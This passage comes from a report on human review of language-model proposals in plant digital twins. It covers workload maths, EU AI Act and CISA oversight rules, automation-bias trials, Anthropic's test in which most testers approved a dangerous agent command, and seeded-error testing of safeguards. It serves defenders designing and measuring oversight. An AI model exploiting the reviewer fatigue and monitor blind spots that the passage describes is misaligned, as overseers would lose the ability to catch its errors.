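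An average of six minutes can hide large differences between proposals:

| Type | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data queries | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Routine schedule changes | 45 | 6 | 270 |
| Unusual schedule changes | 12 | 15 | 180 |
| Changes that could hurt someone | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| All | 120 | 6 on average | 720 |

Routing sends each type to a suitable kind of review. If the reviewer checks only one query in ten, checking queries takes 18 minutes instead of 180, and the total falls to 558 minutes, which is still too much for one person.

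Reviewing similar proposals in groups can save time. If the reviewer handled the routine changes in nine groups of five, at 12 minutes a group, those changes would take 108 minutes instead of 270. The total review time would then be 396 minutes, or 83% of the shift.

That looks comfortable, but proposals don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely, the standard queueing formula for one reviewer gives the long-run average wait:

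wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time

With the quick reviews gone, the remaining 30 take an average of 13.2 minutes each. The wait is 0.825 ÷ 0.175 × 13.2, or about 62 minutes. It would be somewhat shorter in a single shift that starts with an empty queue. The table also shows the equivalent results for two reviewers.

| Arrangement | Work (minutes) | Time available (minutes) | Load | Average wait |
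|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, everything | 720 | 480 | 150% | Grows all shift |
| One reviewer, routing | 558 | 480 | 116% | Grows all shift |
| One reviewer, routing and grouping | 396 | 480 | 83% | About an hour |
| Two reviewers, everything | 720 | 960 | 75% | About 8 minutes |
| Two reviewers, routing and grouping | 396 | 960 | 41% | About 3 minutes |

A second reviewer shortens the wait far more than one would expect from the 83% load, because one person can take new proposals while the other spends half an hour on a difficult one. It is also the most expensive option, since staffing one extra post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. A cheaper alternative is for a single reviewer to take urgent proposals first and check the sampled queries in quiet periods.

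Grouping delays routine changes. They arrive about every 11 minutes, so the first in a group of five waits about 43 minutes for the fifth. The twin also has to simulate all five together, since each might pass alone but the combination might break a limit. The reviewer must be able to reject one change without rejecting the rest.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its rule on human oversight, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves room to sort decisions as above. The supplier must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things:

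| What they must be able to do | What this could mean for a twin |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Training that includes known error rates |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Regular reminders and tests with known errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Units, sources and error margins on the screen |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | A way to reject proposals and run the plant without the model |
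| Intervene or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button with a tested safe state for each process |

Article 14 requires a second person's confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Whether a twin's language model is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines this as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Systems used only for purposes such as user assistance or optimisation don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, so Article 14 doesn't apply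 yet.

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or AI that is itself such a product | From 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | Not directly; equivalent requirements in machinery law are due by 2 August 2028 |
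| Assistant whose failure would endanger nobody | Not at all, unless another high-risk category covers it |

Austria's telecoms regulator RTR sets out the list of infrastructure, which is short and doesn't include chemical plants. *Recital 55*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a data centre. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the category a "narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, where it summarises the Commission's draft guidelines.

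The Greek grid assistant only reads data and runs simulations, so it would probably not be covered, but it probably would be if it decided when to disconnect an overloaded line. A real version of Ko and Lin's robot lines might come under machinery law.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change, so an operator should determine whether it does before upgrading.

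It is also unclear how anyone will prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points to the lack of clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether a reviewer understands a system well enough. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The staffing example supports this, because a plant can give one reviewer 120 proposals even if the supplier provides an excellent screen. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no maximum workload.

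### What CISA and its partners recommend

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary, but it deals more directly with industrial equipment. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, which is stronger than the call for caution that a Darktrace executive described to SC Media. The guidance describes language models as typically used in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and a model that can send commands to a conveyor goes well beyond those uses.

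When a system only makes recommendations, CISA and its partners suggest putting them through the plant's existing process for managing changes, which is practical because that process already specifies who may approve what. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state should trigger human intervention when AI updates the control logic itself.

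The guidance also calls for operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control only works if staff still know how to run the plant that way, and according to the guidance, heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. A plant could run one shift a month without the model to keep staff in practice.

Finally, operators should know how often the system misses real problems, how often it raises false alarms, and the ratio of false alarms to real problems. Suppose 3 of 100 proposals are wrong, and an automatic check flags all three but also flags ten good ones. Then 10 of its 13 warnings (77%) are false, and a reviewer who has learned this may dismiss the three correct warnings too.

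## Measuring how many errors the safeguards miss

A plant's approval log records how often reviewers accept proposals, but not whether they would notice a bad one. Suppose 950 of 960 proposals are correct. A perfect reviewer would approve about 99% of the 960, and someone who clicked "Accept" without reading would approve 100%. These rates are nearly the same, so the plant has to test what happens when a proposal is wrong.

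### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias takes two forms. People act on wrong advice from an automated system, and they overlook problems the system doesn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

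An approval screen can create the same problem. A reviewer who accepts a proposal can move on, but one who changes it has to wait for a new simulation, which took nearly three minutes in Ko and Lin's prototype. Simulating likely alternatives in advance would make it easier to disagree.

People also pay less attention when they approve requests repeatedly, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked for approval by default before running a command, and users who clicked "approve" all day stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

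Rare errors are hard to find. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, such as a weapon in luggage. If one proposal in 96 is wrong, a reviewer may read dozens of good ones before the first bad one, and will have little practice at spotting it. A better language model can make this worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

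### Medical trials with wrong advice

Most of the good trials come from medicine, where researchers can safely give professionals wrong advice about invented patients. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

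*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult the model. The effect on those who did was therefore probably larger than the average effect across all participants. A reviewer in a plant can't skip the model's advice, because that advice is what they are reviewing.

An older experiment found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

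Other studies are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), which is much closer to the error rate plant operators would want. Pathologists adopted the AI's error and lost accuracy in 12 of those 120 readings. They may have got some of the other 108 wrong even without the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the rate of automation bias among pathologists at about 7%. Time pressure didn't increase the rate, although there may have been too few cases to tell.

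*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Expertise seems to explain much of the difference. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks from their own field. Several of the other nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. An experienced operator who knows the plant should therefore do better than the most alarming results suggest.

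Expert review can also work with language models. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, and cases had fewer errors overall when a cardiologist oversaw the model. But the 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

These percentages are not forecasts for a control room. A physician in a trial usually works on one case at a time, without alarms. In several trials, the AI was also wrong in a third to a half of the cases, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. Reviewers in a plant with good automatic checks have far fewer such chances.

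### Control rooms and coding agents

The study closest to a twin operator's work is Ung's (2025) *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*. Ung built a simulated chemical plant in which one fault could set off many alarms at once, and ran two experiments with 20 participants each. A diagnostic tool that worked properly improved participants' awareness of the situation and reduced their mental workload. When the tool gave wrong diagnoses, participants were slower, less accurate and less aware of what was happening. They reported trusting the tool less but kept following its wrong diagnoses.

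A plant that surveys its operators could therefore be wrongly reassured when they say they don't trust the model much, because they may still do what it suggests. The samples are small, though, and Ung recommends further work with experienced operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) also leaves that work to be done. It compared four levels of support, one of them with AI, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its groups of 23 were larger, but consisted mainly of chemical engineering students.

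The largest test of approvals comes from software. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and answered the agent's requests for permission. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

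In ordinary use, customers approve 97% of such requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them, or they may disagree with more of them. Either way, it seems better to ask an operator to review one complete schedule than 20 separate moves.

Anthropic was about to replace most of these approvals with an automatic check, so it stood to benefit if human reviewers did poorly. The testers also had nothing at stake, because they weren't working on their own projects. An operator responsible for a reactor would surely catch more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to operators too, since a long shift is just as repetitive.

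### Averages across hundreds of experiments

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. Together, people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the result depended mostly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while people and AI together did well at creating content. It also reports that experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

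The follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

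These averages suggest that a reviewer who repeats what software already does well will add little and may overrule correct proposals. A plant may still have good reason to keep its reviewer, because the averages weight every task equally, and a lower average may be acceptable if it means avoiding one burst vessel.

### Ten errors among 960 proposals

Suppose a language model makes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are wrong. Automatic checks stop 40 of the wrong ones and reject no correct ones, so 960 proposals reach the reviewer, with ten errors among them. In a separate test on all 50 errors, the reviewer caught 60%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives a reassuring answer:

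50 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 4 errors left

But suppose the reviewer's results in that test looked like this:

| | Errors the checks stop | Errors the checks miss | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Reviewer misses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The reviewer's 60% catch rate is accurate, but most of the errors caught are ones the software would have stopped anyway, such as a negative target. The ten errors that get past the software look plausible, and the reviewer catches only two of them (20%). That leaves eight errors, twice the four predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

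Multiplying catch rates works only if the reviewer is equally good at catching the errors that the checks stop and the errors that they miss. Usually, the features that make an error hard for the checks to find, such as a believable number or a bad sensor that feeds every screen, also make it hard for the reviewer to find.

Anthropic's test shows this with real data, because its automatic check judged the same commands as the testers. The counts it reports give the following table:

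| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5.2% of those that it allowed. If a plant had added human review after the automatic check and relied on the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6%, it would have expected people to catch about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but the testers caught only six.

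The overlap can also be smaller than expected by chance, and a plant should aim for this. A reviewer who knows that the hospital has moved an operation can catch an error that no software could find. In the example, such a reviewer might catch nine of the ten remaining errors even if they were poor at spotting wrong units.

If the reviewer also rejects 2% of the 950 correct proposals, the plant loses 19 good ones. With a 20% catch rate, only 2 of the reviewer's 21 rejections would be right.

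### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers could write down their own decision before they see the model's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of a 2026 study with nearly 800 participants, reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI that assessed skin conditions if they saw its answer first.

A randomised trial did not find that seeing an AI's answer first made clinicians less accurate. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. However, the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so following it was usually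 right, and the trial gives little evidence of how well people catch rare mistakes.

The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. In a plant, the software should therefore hide the reviewer's judgement from the model. A first answer can also influence the person who gave it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* seemed reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right.

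On balance, it is worth the time to have reviewers judge a few dangerous proposals before they see the twin's prediction, and one short question may be enough. For example, the screen could display "What temperature do you expect after this change?" and then show the twin's prediction next to the reviewer's answer. If the two differed greatly, both would need explaining.

### Showing uncertainty

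Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score averaged from three other language models. This group did 7.6 points better than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4–13.9), but the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light helped more.

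A traffic light would be less useful in a plant than in the trial, because wrong proposals are rarer in a plant. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong proposals and 5% of correct ones. If half of the proposals are wrong, as in the trial, 95% of red lights mark a wrong proposal. If ten of 960 proposals are wrong, that share falls to 16%.

A reassuring signal can also mislead reviewers. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged whether patients were about to need emergency care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50–60%, but the least accurate ones worsened it by over 100%, even when the screen also showed data that contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which seems to have outweighed the other information on the screen.

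If sensor data is bad, the three models behind a light like the one in the trial would probably all use it, and could agree on green. A twin's screen should therefore show where the uncertainty comes from, such as a missing reading or the twin's usual error, as well as a colour.

### Explanations and sources

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but they compared experiments that also differed in other ways. In the study that Columbia describes, explanations produced the largest improvement in laypeople's accuracy when the AI was right (about 13%) and the largest decline when it was wrong (about 21%). Physicians' accuracy held steady. They could check an explanation against what they already knew, while laypeople had little else to rely on.

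Even professionals can miss an AI's errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI that explained its predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

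In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When physicians thought no citation supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Because the physicians judged the citations themselves, harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a warning for any digital twin that quotes manuals, since an outdated page could seem to support a wrong answer.

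The most useful explanation for a plant is one the reviewer can check. "Line 2 has spare capacity" is hard to judge, but the reviewer can compare "Line 2 finished 83 instruments in the last hour" with the counter on the line.

### Training and experience

Wrong advice lowered the scores of the 44 physicians in Pakistan even though they had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. The course may have reduced this effect but didn't prevent it. The trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure any reduction.

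There is better evidence that experience in the job itself helps. The most experienced radiologists lost the least accuracy, and in the study that Columbia describes, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. This is a reason for a plant not to give the approval screen to its newest member of staff. It is also another reason to run occasional shifts without the model, since operators need their own expectations to compare with its proposals.

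Training could include practice on seeded errors, with an explanation immediately afterwards. That seems more likely to help than a lecture on automation bias, but none of these trials tested it.

### A second reviewer

Software makes a good second reviewer if it works differently from the model. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it didn't get worse over a session. But 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the check and the testers, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. A second call to the same language model is a weaker choice, and it made results worse for the smallest model in OperAItor.

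None of these experiments tested adding a second reviewer. In the example with eight remaining errors, a colleague who also caught 20% of errors would leave 6.4 on average if the two people's mistakes were unrelated. If the colleague looked at the same screen and missed the same errors, all eight would remain. Knowing that someone else will check may also make both people less careful.

Dividing the work is better. For example, the requester and an engineer check a change to a safety limit for different things. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI also did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this was again only an association.

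### Planting errors at each checkpoint

Published results vary so widely that a plant has to measure its own safeguards. The basic method is to insert errors deliberately and record what happens to each one.

| Where | Seeded error | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The structured version names line 3 instead of line 2 | The restatement |
| Measurements | A thermometer reads 5 °C low | Comparison with another sensor |
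| Documents | The search returns last year's tank limit | The document register |
| Twin | A processing time is in hours instead of minutes | A replay of recorded production |
| Tool call | One of two power lines is missing | Comparison with the request |
| Simulation | The run stops after 20 of 30 minutes | The rule for incomplete runs |
| Approval screen | The new schedule makes another set late | The reviewer |

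Most of these tests belong in a separate copy of the system, where a false temperature can't mislead anyone running the plant. In the copy, an error should continue to the later checkpoints even after an earlier one has caught it. Otherwise, the plant's staff can't learn how the later safeguards would handle it or fill in a table like the ones above.

Tests of reviewers are more realistic during normal work. The software could add an invented proposal to the queue, marked as a test in a way the reviewer can't see. The approval gate must then block the proposal whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic did something similar by changing only the text on the screen, so that no dangerous command could run. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when, and should see the answer immediately after each one. If managers punish reviewers for their results, reviewers will protect themselves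 by rejecting anything unusual.

Test errors shouldn't be too frequent, because a reviewer who expects one every ten minutes will be more alert than usual. At one test error per 100 proposals, 30 test errors would take 3,000 proposals, or about 38 shifts for a reviewer who handles 80 proposals a shift.

The next step is to switch off one safeguard at a time in the copy, as was done with the Greek grid assistant. If no more errors get through, either another safeguard catches the same errors or the seeded errors included none that the disabled safeguard would catch. The equivalent test for human review is to remove one piece of evidence from the screen, such as the "no change" column, and see whether reviewers catch fewer errors.

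The researchers at Ohio State University recommend testing people and AI together with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A plant could do this in its copy by using a weaker model for some of the tests. It should then record more than the number of errors caught:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The share caught at each checkpoint, and the share that passed all of them | The designers can only plant errors that they have thought of |
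| False alarms | Correct proposals that a check or a reviewer rejects | Few false alarms may mean that nobody is checking |
| Review time | The median for each type of proposal and each hour of the shift | A long review may only be an interruption |
| Overrides | How often reviewers change or reject a proposal, and whether the result was better | A high rate may mean that the model is poor, not that the review is good |
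| Outcomes | Late sets, spoiled batches, exceeded limits and near misses | Serious accidents are too rare to show a trend |

Plant staff can judge an override by simulating both the original proposal and the reviewer's version in the digital twin. The comparison is only as accurate as the twin, so staff should add the actual outcome whenever they know it.

### What 30 out of 30 means

Suppose the safeguards catch all 30 seeded errors. The formula for tests without a failure, which gave the bounds for the Greek grid, also applies here:

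0.05^(1/30) = 0.905

At 95% confidence, the safeguards may still miss up to 9.5% of errors. At that rate, if 50 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong, almost five errors would go undetected.

| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the 30 errors are split evenly among six types, the first row applies to each type. Catching all five errors of one type is compatible with missing almost half of the errors of that type. A plant with limited time should therefore concentrate its tests on the errors that could hurt someone. A single miss also raises the highest plausible miss rate a lot, to 14.9% if the safeguards catch 29 of 30 errors.

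Repeating similar seeded errors adds little evidence, so 30 versions of the same wrong unit are closer to one test than to 30. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. The best source of new tests is real errors that people discover later, because the safeguards have already missed them once.

### When to test again

A good result applies only to the system the plant tested. In its article, for example, Anthropic compares its agent with a competitor's and warns in a footnote that a new version of the competitor's safety check released the week before could change the results.

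| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new language model, or an update by its supplier | All automatic tests, and the reviewers |
| A new prompt or tool | All automatic tests, and the reviewers if the proposals look different |
| A replaced, moved or recalibrated sensor | Its binding, permitted range and physical balances, and the twin's predictions that use it |
| New equipment, products or layout | The twin against recorded data, the request checks, and new seeded errors for the part that changed |
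| A new approval screen or shift pattern | The reviewers |

A plant that upgrades to a better model still needs to test its reviewers again. A better model makes fewer errors, but they are less obvious, and the people who check it may relax, as the recruiters did. The plant could halve the number of wrong proposals and still have as many undetected errors as before.

Even small changes to a safeguard need a full set of automatic tests because fixing one weakness can create another. Apollo Research, an outside company, tested Anthropic's automatic check on new attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The plant should keep some seeded errors secret from the people who adjust the system, or they may fix only the test cases.

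### Warning signs between tests

Some changes happen gradually, so no single event tells the plant to test again. The log can reveal several of them:

- Reviews become faster although the proposals are no simpler, especially late in a shift.
- Reviewers stop changing or rejecting proposals, or one reviewer rejects far fewer than colleagues who see the same kind of work.
- An automatic check suddenly flags many more proposals, which may mean a bad sensor, or none at all, which may mean that the check has stopped working.
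- The twin's predictions move further from the measurements.
- People find ways around the approvals. Almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. In a plant, the equivalent is a list of pre-approved changes that keeps growing.
- Staff discover an error after someone has approved it.

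The last of these is the most important. Even one case is a reason to look through similar approvals, because the reviewer has probably seen the same kind of error before.

The plant should decide in advance how to respond to each warning. It could, for instance, suspend a type of proposal when a reviewer misses two seeded errors in a row. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of seeded errors will miss both errors in 4% of pairs by chance, so the plant should check the screen, the workload and the data before it checks the reviewer.
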